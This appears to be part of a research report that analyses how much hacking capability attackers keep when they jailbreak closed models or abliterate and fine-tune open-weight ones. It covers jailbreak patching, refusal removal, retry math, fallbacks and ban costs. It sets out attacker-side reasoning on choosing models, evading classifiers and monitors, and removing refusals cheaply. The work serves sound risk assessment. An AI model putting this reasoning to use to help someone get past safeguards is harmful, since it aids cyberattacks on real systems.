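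The provider can also patch the jailbreak. If it takes *F* hours to find a working jailbreak, which then lasts *L* hours before the provider blocks it, an attacker who keeps starting again has a working one for this share of the time:

*L* ÷ (*L* + *F*)

If finding a jailbreak takes six hours, as it took AISI with GPT-5.5, and each one works for a day before it is patched, the attacker has a working jailbreak 80% of the time. If finding one takes 40 times as long, the share falls to 9%. Quick patches therefore achieve little unless new jailbreaks are hard to find.

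Anthropic is trying to shorten how long a jailbreak works. It has set up a team to monitor reports of important jailbreaks around the clock and a programme for researchers to submit them. The 30 days of stored traffic should also help it find other accounts that used the same technique. None of this applies to a private copy of an open-weight model, so a technique that works once will keep working.

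Patches and bans cannot undo the help an attacker has already received. A finished exploit still works after the provider bans the account, so a ban does more to stop an attack that relies on the model throughout than one that needs a single piece of code. Patches can also inconvenience legitimate users, as Anthropic's new classifier did. Providers can only patch jailbreaks they notice, so a technique that a careful attacker keeps secret and uses sparingly may last for months.

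## How much capability survives when safeguards are bypassed or removed

Getting past a model's refusals can make it less capable. A jailbreak leaves the weights unchanged. Fine-tuning trains the model further until it complies, and abliteration removes the internal signal that leads to a refusal. Attackers mostly have to rely on jailbreaks for closed models, because fine-tuning and abliteration normally require a copy of the weights.

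### OpenAI's harmful fine-tuning of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a study of how dangerous an attacker could make its open-weight model, gpt-oss. The researchers point out that developers had been judging open releases by how often the released model refused unsafe requests, even though a determined attacker would retrain the model first. They therefore retrained gpt-oss to cause harm before OpenAI released it. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

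Training the model with reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests, cut its refusal rate to nearly 0%. The model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

Separately, the researchers trained the model on capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into practice systems to find hidden text. They used 264 challenges, gave the model a web browser and standard security tools, and blocked websites that contained solutions. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test and counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts.

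The contest training made little difference. The score on professional challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model. The researchers also tested the models on five simulated networks, four of which they rated easy. Without hints, no model, including o3, completed any of the five.

Removing refusals could not have helped in these tests, because the original gpt-oss never refused a hacking task. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as giving up too early, wasting time on slow commands and mishandling tools. Other ways of getting more out of the model added at most four percentage points. The researchers estimated that solving 75% of the professional challenges would take 367 attempts at each. An attacker could make that many attempts in private, for example when searching open-source code for flaws, but making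 them on a live system would probably attract attention.

The study compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models only in biology. The fine-tuned version was generally stronger there than DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, but the researchers had not fine-tuned those models, so the comparison favours gpt-oss. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives a rough comparison for hacking. In its tests, four models, including gpt-oss, scored between 17% and 27% on Cybench, a set of 40 professional contest challenges.

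OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) calls the fine-tuned gpt-oss model's hacking results comparable to o3's, while another OpenAI document, by Wallace and colleagues, describes them as lower. In both accounts, fine-tuned gpt-oss and o3 fell short of the level that OpenAI classed as high risk, which contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

These scores are out of date. In July 2026 Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones and, according to Forkast, finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Extra training may also give newer models more than a small benefit. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai produced GLM-5.3 solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, and that the ExploitBench score in Z.ai's tests more than doubled. Few attackers could match Z.ai's training programme, but a well-funded state might. Testing an open-weight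 model at release, even in a harmful version, may therefore underestimate what someone can later build from the same weights.

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) found that using even a small amount of computing power to improve an AI agent substantially raised its performance on a set of hacking challenges. Repeatedly refining the prompt worked better than just trying again.

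### The jailbreak tax

A jailbreak can get a model to answer while making the answer worse. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measures this as the share of the model's normal performance that is lost:

jailbreak tax = 1 − (score when jailbroken ÷ score without safeguards)

A model that normally answers 80% of questions correctly but only 60% under a jailbreak has lost 25% of its original accuracy, which is called the jailbreak tax. The calculation includes only successful jailbreaks, so refusals are not counted as lost ability.

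Jailbreaks reduce the performance of the strongest models much less than that of weaker ones. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude models, using five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its performance, while Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when allowed to reason at length. Most of the jailbreaks hid the request in a cipher, which the weaker models often could not decode. The strongest jailbreak, an automated attack on the classifiers, reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only 2%.

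Even with the average loss, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 outscored an unjailbroken Sonnet 4.5 on all five tests. A stronger model that has been jailbroken can therefore be more useful than a weaker one that needs no jailbreak, at least for answering questions.

Hacking more closely resembles the long biology research tasks in another of Zhu and colleagues' experiments, which an AI agent carried out using tools. They tried nine jailbreaks on a version of Opus 4.6 that had no refusals to overcome, so any drop in performance came from the jailbreak itself. The jailbreaks reduced performance by 40% on average, compared with 8% to 15% for the same model on the question sets. The reduction was only 1.7% with one simple cipher, but 75.6% with the most damaging jailbreak.

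An agent has to keep up the disguise at every step, or a monitor will see what it is doing. In this experiment the agents often slipped back into plain English, so a real provider might have caught many of them. Zhu and colleagues call the results preliminary and expect that a skilled attacker could adapt the jailbreaks to lose less capability.

These losses may not apply to the jailbreaks that hackers actually use. The criminals in Cisco Talos's chat logs mostly claimed to own their targets or split up their tasks. A false claim of ownership leaves the technical work in plain language, so it should reduce the model's capability little, if at all. Splitting up an attack reduces capability more, because the attacker has to put the results together and the model cannot plan the whole operation. By contrast, the best public jailbreak in CAISI's tests tended to make GLM-5.2's answers less detailed.

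### What abliteration does to general ability

Most studies find that abliteration barely changes scores on general knowledge tests. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) measured six models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. The largest change was a fall of 2.1 percentage points. But the models had room to answer only with a letter, so the test could have missed damage to longer reasoning.

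*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) used harder tests and found larger losses. Removing the refusal signal from four reasoning models typically lowered their performance on difficult maths, science and logic problems by 5% to 30%. The researchers suggest that refusal and general ability partly share the same internal signals.

How much capability survives also depends on the method used to remove refusals. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, made 42 edited versions of ten open-weight models and averaged their scores on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and coding. The changes ranged from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.9. In a further experiment, Young adjusted one of the methods to suit the design of certain models, which removed more refusals, but one model lost 21.4 points.

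Editing a model to remove refusals also works better on some requests than on others. In *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) edited 24 models of up to a trillion parameters to remove refusals of hacking requests specifically. Kimi K2's refusal rate fell from 100% to 7% on their own hacking questions, but only from 88% to 51% on a set they assembled from public benchmarks. Edited models complied most readily with requests similar to those used to make the edit. An attacker who tests an edited model on a few familiar requests may therefore overestimate how much it will help with others.

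The largest MMLU loss among the 24 models was 2.8 points, but Hadetskyi and colleagues did not test whether the edited models became better or worse at hacking. They work for a company that wants unrestricted models for authorised security testing, so they have a commercial interest in the method.

### Coding and security tasks

Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026), in *Willing but Unable*, came closer to a hacking test. They asked three sizes of one coding model to take 70 safe programs and add a security flaw that would let an attacker send commands to each program's database. They repeated each request three times, before and after abliteration, and checked the code with automated tools and manual review.

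| Parameters | Programs | Refused by original | Flaw inserted by original | Flaw inserted by edited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Longer web applications | 0% | 32% | 25% |
| 3 billion | Short samples | 7% | 50% | 48% |
| 7 billion | Longer web applications | 73% | 22% | 90% |
| 7 billion | Short samples | 5% | 94% | 89% |
| 14 billion | Longer web applications | 100% | 0% | 88% |
| 14 billion | Short samples | 100% | 0% | 97% |

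After the edit, refusals fell to nearly zero at every model size. The largest model went from inserting none of the flaws to inserting almost all of them, so it already had the ability but had been refusing. The smallest model had rarely refused, and the edit did not improve its results. It often copied the safe code and added a comment, or changed the wrong part. Whenever the original model already complied with most requests, the edited version did slightly worse, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

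*Ablating Safety* (Isaac and Gervais, 2026) tested models of at most 3 billion parameters on defensive work, such as classifying vulnerabilities and repairing code. Suppressing the refusal signal while the models were running, without changing their weights, raised the average security score only from 0.46 to 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it raised the share of harmful requests the models complied with from 10% to 47%. Training on security tasks raised the score to 0.87, with harmful compliance at 13%. Lack of skill limited these small models much more than refusals did.

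There is little direct evidence on how much offensive hacking capability survives when safeguards are bypassed or removed. Inserting a known type of flaw is much easier than exploiting one in Chrome, and Isaac and Gervais deliberately excluded attacks on live systems. A better experiment would run a strong open-weight model and an abliterated copy on the same ExploitBench tasks, with the same tools and number of attempts.

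### Why a fully compliant copy can be a worse hacker

When a model already accepts a task, as GLM-5.2 did with CAISI's exploit-building tasks, abliteration gives the attacker no benefit and may make the model less capable, so the attacker would do better to use the original model.

Minor damage to a model can also add up over a long attack. If an attack takes 32 steps, as in The Last Ones, and each step independently succeeds 99% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 72% of the time. If the success rate per step falls to 97%, the attack succeeds about 38% of the time. A loss of two points on a short test could nearly halve the chance of completing a long task. The real effect should be smaller, because an agent can notice some of its mistakes and try again. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) gives a similar reason for testing edited models on maths problems,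 where a small disturbance early in the working can lead to a wrong final answer.

Abliteration can change a model's judgement as well as its skill. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compared two models with their abliterated versions on a decision-making task. The original models made all 10,800 of their decisions without refusing, yet the abliterated versions made more optimistic choices. Expressed confidence rose in one model and fell in the other. In a hacking agent, too much optimism could mean pursuing an exploit that will not work or taking a step that sets off an alarm. Nobody has shown this in a hacking test, but general knowledge scores probably wouldn't reveal it.

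Fine-tuning for compliance alone carries a similar risk, because it trains a model to answer whether or not the answer works. A developer can reduce it by also training on problems with checkable solutions, but this takes more data and skill than removing refusals.

### What removal costs the attacker

Removing refusals can be cheap, even for a large model. Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* describes an evaluation in which an expert spent less than $500 on computing and about ten hours reducing Kimi K2.5's refusals on standard tests of harmful requests from 100% to 5%. The evaluators reported that the model kept nearly all its capabilities. These figures exclude the expert's training, which a novice would lack.

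A novice may not need that training, because other people share edited models. Young tested eight public ones, and four refused less than the best version Young made from the same original. Their average capability scores were within one point of the originals'. Anyone who downloads such a model has to trust the person who edited it, and may not know what else has changed.

Running a large model is often harder than editing it. Carleo and colleagues ran their small models on a laptop without a dedicated graphics chip. Hadetskyi and colleagues used eight data-centre chips with a total of 1.1 terabytes of memory. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast, so they would not fit in that memory. Renting more chips adds a cost for as long as the attack lasts.

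Compression reduces the memory a model needs, often with little loss of skill. *AVIATOR* (2025) tested a 32-billion-parameter model on inserting vulnerabilities into code. Storing each parameter in 4 bits barely changed its success rate. At 2 bits it still succeeded 92.4% of the time on one set of programs, compared with 75.2% for an uncompressed 7-billion-parameter model that needed about the same memory. At 1 bit its performance collapsed. An attacker with limited hardware may therefore do better to compress a larger model than to choose a smaller one. Kimi K3's files already average about 4 bits per parameter, so they can't be shrunk as much.

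People who rely on someone else to host the edited model have less privacy than if they ran it themselves. A criminal host may not care how they use it, but could still steal their data or hand it to the police.

### How well built-in protections last

Developers can try to leave dangerous knowledge out of a model, so that it has less to provide if its refusals are removed. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the use of several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without the same reduction in biology data. After both models were trained to stop refusing, they scored about the same on biology tests, so the reduction had no clear effect.

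Filtering would probably be even less effective against hacking, because a useful coding model needs much of the same knowledge. An agent can also look up a missing fact or read the software's documentation. In OpenAI's hacking tests, gpt-oss failed mainly because it planned poorly and used tools badly. Removing planning and tool-use skills would also make a model less useful for legitimate work.

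Other defences try to make refusals harder to remove. One training method in Young's review of earlier research cut the success rate of one refusal-removing attack on an 8-billion-parameter model from 53% to 10%. But in another study, models with defences against harmful fine-tuning were still vulnerable to abliteration. An attacker who could choose the best of 96 edits succeeded 79% to 98% of the time. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why defences against harmful fine-tuning weaken when an attacker keeps training. It also notes that an attacker needs a model that is both compliant and capable, so a defence can succeed by making the modified model useless.

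Deception is a newer approach. *Fool's Gold* (2026) proposes defences that change what a model produces after an attacker has removed its refusals. The model might, for example, give convincing but false answers to dangerous questions. This could work better in biology than in hacking, because someone with a false laboratory procedure might spend weeks finding out that it fails, whereas a hacker can run code in a test environment and see at once whether it works.

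Refusals are not consistently harder to remove from newer models. Young applied the same methods and compute limits to older and newer models from the same developers. After one kind of edit, a newer model refused 65% of harmful requests, while its predecessor refused 4%. With a different method and another developer's models, the newer model refused 0.6% and the older one 27%. Resistance to one method is also a poor predictor of resistance to others. A publicly shared edited version of the model that refused 65% of requests refused only 0.7%.

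Developers still advertise how often their open-weight models refuse. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the company's new model refuses or deflects 88.9% of harmful requests. These refusals should help people who use the model as released, including companies that offer it to the public. But the figure does not predict what an edited copy will do, which is why Wallace and colleagues objected to judging open releases by refusal rates.

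When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it judged that the model's hacking ability called for extra safety testing, so it instead planned to hold back the weights for about two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model. During that time, it offered access through its own service, where it could still monitor users, block requests or change the safeguards.

The delay also gave the partners a chance to find and report software flaws before attackers had private copies of the model. But two weeks is a short time to find a flaw, write a fix and get users to install it, so many users would remain exposed. Z.ai's restriction was temporary by design, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have no fixed date after which anyone can use their most permissive hacking models without approval.

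## Combining capability and compliance in one measure

An attacker choosing between a modified open-weight model and a stronger closed one needs to consider both how capable each model is and how often it will help. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them. The product is a useful starting point, but it is accurate only under conditions that real attacks often don't meet.

### Capability times compliance

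Suppose a model scores *S* on a set of tasks when it attempts all of them, but attempts only a share *c* when an attacker asks. Its refusal-adjusted score is:

*c* × *S*

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, call the product of capability and compliance "effective dangerous capability". They measure capability with harmless multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and hacking, and compliance with a separate set of harmful requests, 516 of them about cyberattacks. The "safety gap" is how much the product rises when someone removes an open-weight model's refusals.

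In Meta's Llama 3 family, accuracy on the biology questions ranged from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. Removing refusals barely changed accuracy but typically raised compliance from under 5% to as much as 95%. For a model with 85% accuracy, raising compliance from 5% to 95% would increase the product of accuracy and compliance from about 4% to 81%. The safety gap was wider for larger models because they had more knowledge that users could get only once refusals were removed.

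Dombrowski and colleagues describe the product as only a proxy, since a model may be worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones. The product also doesn't correct for guessing, so a fully compliant model that knew nothing would still have an effective dangerous capability of 25% on questions with four options.

### Break-even compliance

The product gives a quick comparison between a stronger model that sometimes refuses and a weaker one that never does. If the weaker model scores *W*, the two are equally useful when *c* × *S* = *W*. The break-even compliance rate is therefore:

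*W* ÷ *S*

In CAISI's July 2026 assessment, GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the ExploitBench flags. The table shows how often each closed model would have to comply to match that score.

| Closed model | Share of flags earned | Break-even compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 56% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 53% |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 37% |

These rates illustrate the method and are not findings about the models. Nobody has published the share of ExploitBench tasks that the public versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 would carry out, and Mythos Preview had no public version. Compliance rates for openly malicious requests can't be used instead, because GLM-5.2 refused most of those requests but accepted every exploit-building task. Its assumed compliance rate of 100% is based on only ten tasks.

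The break-even rates also depend on which score the calculation uses. Two weeks later, UK AISI and CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 scored 24% on the same benchmark, which would raise the three rates to 63%, 59% and 42%.

The definition of success can matter even more. In the later assessment, Kimi K3 earned 32% of the flags but did not achieve arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, on any of the 41 bugs. The most capable models achieved it on an average of 20. The break-even rate for Mythos Preview against Kimi K3 would be about 56% if success is measured in flags, but close to zero for an attacker who needs arbitrary code execution, because even occasional help from Mythos Preview would be more useful than a model that never succeeds.

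### When refusals fall on particular tasks

Multiplying averages works only if refusals are unrelated to how likely the model is to succeed. Suppose a model would solve 80% of 50 easy tasks and 20% of 50 hard ones, so that *S* is 50%, and it refuses half of all the tasks. The product is 25%. If the model refuses only the hard tasks, it still solves 40 of the 100. If it refuses only the easy ones, it solves 10. In general, the true score is:

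*c* × *S* + the covariance between compliance and success across tasks

The covariance is positive when the model tends to accept the tasks it is good at, and negative when it tends to refuse them. In hacking it could well be negative, because a classifier may let routine scanning through but block advanced exploit work, where a strong model has the largest advantage over a weak one.

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) measures refusal and skill separately. It has 110 openly malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud and cybercrime, each with several variants. A model has to use between two and eight simulated tools in a sensible order, and it earns partial credit for steps done correctly. Each task also has a harmless version on the same topic, which shows how well the model works when it has little reason to refuse.

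| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Score on harmful tasks not refused | Score on all harmful tasks | Score on harmless twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2% | 91.0% | 13.5% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o | 48.9% | 90.1% | 48.4% | 89.9% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 1.1% | 83.0% | 82.2% | 77.7% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slightly better than Mistral Large 2 at the harmless tasks, but Mistral Large 2 scored six times as high on the harmful ones. This shows that a ranking by capability can reverse once refusals count. These are 2024 models and the tasks are fairly easy, so the result is weak evidence of how well models build exploits.

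For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the product of compliance (14.8%) and the score on tasks it did not refuse (91.0%) is 13.5%, which matches its overall score. The product is still close, at 12.1%, when capability is measured on the harmless twins instead. But on a private set of tasks that Andriushchenko and colleagues held back, the model scored only 37.4% on the harmful tasks it did not refuse. With a jailbreak, that score rose to 80.7%, so the model had the skill. It may have accepted an unusually hard selection of tasks, or made low-effort attempts that the judge did not count as refusals. Either way, when a model refuses most tasks, its score on the rest can be a poor estimate of its capability.

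GPT-4o's results show that an attacker can still get some help from a model that refuses a task. The product of its capability and compliance is 46.0%, but it scored 48.4% overall. The difference implies that it earned an average of about 5% on the tasks it refused, presumably by completing some steps before it stopped.

### Answers that comply but do not help

A simple compliance rate treats a vague answer and a complete one alike. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, proposed a graded score instead:

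score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A language model rates the answer from 1 to 5 for specificity and for convincingness, and the formula uses those ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.5) ÷ 2, or about 0.63. A refusal scores 0, and so does a compliant answer rated 1 on both.

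Souly and colleagues compared this score with human ratings of 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, searching only for refusal phrases overrated the answers by an average of 0.48, while StrongREJECT overrated them by 0.01. But a convincing answer may still be wrong. Also, a person with internet access could give good answers to the test questions within an hour, so a high score does not show that a model can do difficult work.

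Even so, graders can disagree widely about the same answers. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) sent 225 automated attacks each to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. A language model judged 40% of the attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 successful, but one of the researchers read those answers and found no usable harmful content in any of them. The same check lowered GPT-4o's rate from 60.9% to 45.8%. Three graders using the StrongREJECT criteria put Claude Sonnet 4's rate between 1.9% and 11.6%. The exact rates are uncertain because the attacks covered only three requests and a single person did the reading, but the language model's judgments had made a very large difference between the two models look modest.

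A jailbreak can also reduce the quality of the model's work. If the jailbreak tax, the share of normal performance lost, is *t*, the product becomes:

*c* × *S* × (1 − *t*)

A tax of 10% raises GPT-5.5's break-even rate in the ExploitBench illustration from 53% to 58%, and a tax of 40% raises it to 88%. With a tax above about 47%, GPT-5.5 could not match GLM-5.2 even if it always complied. The tax varies so much across jailbreaks and tasks that Zhu and colleagues advise against assuming any loss without testing the particular combination.

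The capability score *S* depends on software as well as the model. Riegler and colleagues put a very small model (1.2 billion parameters) into a pipeline of conventional security tools, and the pipeline found all nine flaws they had planted in a program. Without the hand-built components, the model could not trigger any of them. The team had refined the pipeline on those same flaws, so the perfect score means little by itself, but the contrast shows how much of a score can come from the tools. A fair comparison therefore gives both models the tools the attacker would have.

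### Fallbacks and second models

When a provider passes a declined request to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5, the attacker may still get some help. If the fallback model scores *F*, the expected score is:

*c* × *S* + (1 − *c*) × *F*

*F* has to be the fallback's score with its own safeguards on. The break-even rate becomes (*W* − *F*) ÷ (*S* − *F*). Suppose a closed model with a maximum score of 57.2% hands declined tasks to a fallback that captures 10% of the flags. The compliance rate it needs to match GLM-5.2 falls from 37% to 24%. If the fallback scores at least as high as GLM-5.2, the closed service is the better choice however often its main model declines.

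Attackers can also supply their own fallback, for example by trying GPT-5.5 first and using GLM-5.2 for whatever it refuses. If GPT-5.5 complied 30% of the time, the expected score would be 0.3 × 40.7% + 0.7 × 21.4%, or about 27%. That is better than either model alone, even though 30% is well below the break-even rate of 53%. The break-even rate matters only to an attacker who has to pick one model, because an attacker who can use both benefits from the stronger model at any compliance rate above zero, as long as asking it first has little downside.

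By the same calculation, when GPT-5.5 refuses an attacker who can use GLM-5.2 instead, the attacker's expected score falls from 40.7% to 21.4%. A better open-weight model therefore makes each refusal by a closed model less effective, even if the closed model's safeguards stay the same.

Attackers can also switch between closed models, as Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical report behind FAR.AI's comparison of safeguards. An attacker who uses the best model for each task can get a higher combined score than any single model, and measuring models one at a time doesn't capture this.

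### Retries

In terms of the compliance rate *c*, a model's chance of complying at least once in *k* independent attempts is:

1 − (1 − *c*)^*k*

Repeated attempts can greatly reduce the compliance rate an attacker needs on each attempt. With five attempts per task, break-even rates of 56%, 53% and 37% correspond to 15%, 14% and 9% per attempt. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example, in which a 1% chance of success grows to about 60% over 90 attempts.

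They also tested repetition by sending each of 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B 100 times without changing the wording. With one answer per request, a judge using the StrongREJECT criteria had found no successes. With 100 answers, it found at least one success for half of the requests, and an informal manual check put the figure at about 42%. Counting any answer without a refusal phrase as a success gave 100%, partly because the model sometimes produced incoherent text that contained no refusal.

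The formula works for an average compliance rate only if the model is equally likely to comply with every request. For Llama 2-7B, a 0.7% chance of complying with each of 50 requests would produce successes on about half of them after 100 attempts each. A high chance on 25 requests and no chance on the other 25 would produce the same result. Another 100 attempts each would raise the share to about 75% in the first case but leave it at 50% in the second. Applying the formula to an average therefore overestimates the benefit of retrying whenever the model refuses some requests much more firmly than others.

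Repeated attempts also make the judge's mistakes matter more. If the judge wrongly accepts 1% of useless answers, a request that never gets real help still has a 63% chance of appearing to succeed at least once in 100 attempts.

An attacker can retry after a failed attempt as well as after a refusal. If a model complies half the time and solves 40% of the tasks it attempts, an attacker who asks up to five times but stops after the first attempt, whether or not it works, succeeds about 39% of the time. An attacker who keeps asking until an attempt works, up to the same limit, succeeds 67% of the time if the attempts are independent. In Andriushchenko and colleagues' tests, taking the best of five jailbroken attempts raised Mistral Large 2's average score from 67.4% to 90.8%. That model hardly ever refused, so nearly all of the gain must have come from better attempts. Retrying also helps weaker,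 compliant models, so it does not automatically favour the stronger model. The attacker also has to recognise success, which is easy when an exploit either runs or fails and harder with a plan or an explanation.

### Long tasks

Over a long task, the risk of a block builds up in the same way as the risk of a ban. If each step has an independent chance *h* of triggering a block, the chance of finishing *n* steps without one is:

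(1 − *h*)^*n*

Over 300 steps, the message limit in ExploitBench, the chance is about 74% if *h* is 0.1% and 5% if *h* is 1%. A classifier that rarely blocks a single message can therefore stop most long attacks. A false alarm rate of 1% per message would also interrupt 95% of legitimate tasks of the same length.

Under the same assumptions, the average message count in CAISI's safeguard test would be about 259 out of 300 when *h* is 0.1% and about 94 when *h* is 1%. Only 5% of the tasks run to the end in the 1% case, though a reader might take 94 out of 300 to mean that an attacker gets about a third of the way or finishes about a third of the tasks.

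An attacker who can save the work and resume it elsewhere loses much less. If *h* is 1%, this attacker would be blocked about three times while completing 300 steps, whereas one who had to start again after every block would need about 20 runs on average to finish. The formula for an uninterrupted run therefore fits a fully automated agent better than a skilled person who keeps notes and has spare accounts.

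### Cost and the risk of a ban

An attacker with a budget may care more about the cost of each success than about the chance of success in one run. If a run costs *a* and succeeds with probability *p*, the average cost per success is *a* ÷ *p*. Bans add to it. If each run has a probability *b* of losing the account, and a lost account costs the attacker *B*, the average becomes:

(*a* + *b* × *B*) ÷ *p*

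In an invented example, an open-weight model costs $50 per run and succeeds 10% of the time, so each success costs $500. A closed model costs $85 per run and succeeds in 30% of the runs that finish, but the provider blocks half of all runs and closes the account each time, so the overall success rate is 15%. If a new account costs $40, each success with the closed model costs $700, which is more than with the open-weight model even though the closed model succeeds more often.

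The result depends on the attacker. For a state team, a ban could expose the operation and alert its targets. If the team would pay $10,000 to avoid a ban, the closed model's cost per success rises to about $34,000. But if the open-weight model cannot do the task, more spending on it won't help, and the team may accept the risk of using the closed model.

Finding a jailbreak is an additional cost, but the attacker can spread it over every success achieved before the provider fixes the weakness. If a jailbreak costs $10,000 to find, it adds $500 to the cost of each success when there are 20, and $10 when there are 1,000.

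*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) handles the risk of detection differently, by discounting success more heavily the more calls to the model an attack needs. Each call gives the provider another chance to notice the attack and step in. The discount makes sense for a closed model, but no provider is watching a private copy of an open-weight model, so extra calls only take more time and computing.

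Total harm also depends on how many people try. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates expected harm for each type of attack as the number of attempts per year × the chance of success × the harm per success. It then multiplies AI's contribution by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for a public service, lower for restricted access, and can exceed 1 for open weights. The paper calls this a simplifying assumption. Using one factor for all attacks is probably too crude for hacking, because publishing the weights may have little effect on phishing, since many models will write phishing emails, but a large effect on exploit building.

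### Item response theory and lag in months

Raw scores are hard to compare when evaluators have given different models different tests. CAISI deals with this by using item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for human exams. It gives each model a capability level θ and each task a difficulty level δ. The chance that the model succeeds at the task is:

*p* = σ(θ − δ), where σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*x*))

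A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its capability equals the task's difficulty, and a 73% chance when its capability is one unit higher. A computer finds the capability and difficulty levels that best fit all the recorded successes and failures, so models can be compared on one scale even if they haven't attempted exactly the same tasks. CAISI also used this method to estimate DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on a set of capture-the-flag challenges from its results on a subset.

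CAISI scales its charts so that 400 points correspond to a tenfold increase in the odds of success. A model with a 10% chance of succeeding at a task has odds of 1 to 9. A model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 9, or a chance of about 53%. Estimates based on few tasks are less certain, so UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3, whose level came from ExploitBench alone, a wider margin of error than the other models.

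Evaluators often express a capability gap in months by asking when the leading closed models were at the same level. CAISI found GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, about as capable at hacking as Opus 4.6, released in February, which implies a lag of four months. UK AISI found the same match on short tasks, but GLM-5.2 was closer to Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on its longer simulated attacks, so it gives a range of 4 to 7 months. It had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. CAISI's figure of about 8 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro covers five subjects, so it is not directly comparable.

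A lag in months depends on both the difference in capability and how fast the leading models are improving. If an open-weight model is 200 points behind and the leading models gain 25 points a month, the lag is eight months. If they gain 50 points a month, the lag is four months. The lag can therefore shrink because the leading models are improving faster, even though an attacker using the open-weight model is still at the same disadvantage.

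### Why refusals should not count as failures

Adjusting these charts for refusals by recording each one as a failure would lower the fitted θ, but θ would no longer measure capability. Suppose a model would solve a task 80% of the time but refuses half of all requests. Its observed success rate is 40%, an apparent loss of about 310 points. On a harder task that it would solve 20% of the time, the observed rate is 10%, an apparent loss of only about 140 points. No fixed correction to θ can undo the effect of refusals, because the same refusal rate produces a different loss at each level of difficulty.

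Counting refusals as failures can change a ranking. If all ExploitBench flags were equally difficult, GPT-5.5's 40.7% would put it about 160 points above GLM-5.2. If GPT-5.5 refused half of the tasks and the evaluator counted those refusals as failures, it would score 20.4% and fall slightly below GLM-5.2. A reader of the chart would mistake the higher refusal rate for a loss of skill, and a later jailbreak for a sudden gain.

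Counting refusals as failures would also distort estimates of task difficulty. If several models refuse a task they could easily solve, the task's estimated difficulty will be too high, and any compliant model that solves it will look more capable than it is. Leaving out refused tasks avoids this problem, but it biases a model's capability estimate if the model tends to refuse tasks it would do unusually well or badly on.

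CAISI reduced the problem by switching off the closed models' system-level safeguards for its capability tests. To get a refusal-adjusted score as well, an evaluator could run the public version on the same tasks and record refusals, blocks and successes separately. The unrestricted runs would measure capability, and the public runs would show how likely the public version is to carry out each task. Multiplying the two figures for each task before averaging would account for refusals that fall mainly on hard tasks.

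Nguyen and colleagues argue against using a single number, because it hides whether a model is safe because it refuses firmly, answers poorly or makes repeated attempts expensive. They suggest a curve showing how many requests succeed as the number of attempts grows. For hacking, the horizontal axis could instead show money spent, including the cost of lost accounts. The same curve could then show results for a novice with $50 and a criminal group with $50,000.

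## Weaker compliant models against stronger refusing ones

Nobody has published such a curve for an open-weight model and a closed model with its safeguards on. But between July and October 2026, several evaluators tested open-weight and closed models on the same or similar hacking tasks. They mostly ran the closed models with safeguards off, so the results show the closed models' lead before refusals reduce it. The lead varies a lot by task. The best open-weight model tested can turn a published Firefox fix into a working attack for about $1,000, but closed models are still far ahead on long attacks across a network.

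### AISI's estimate of the lag

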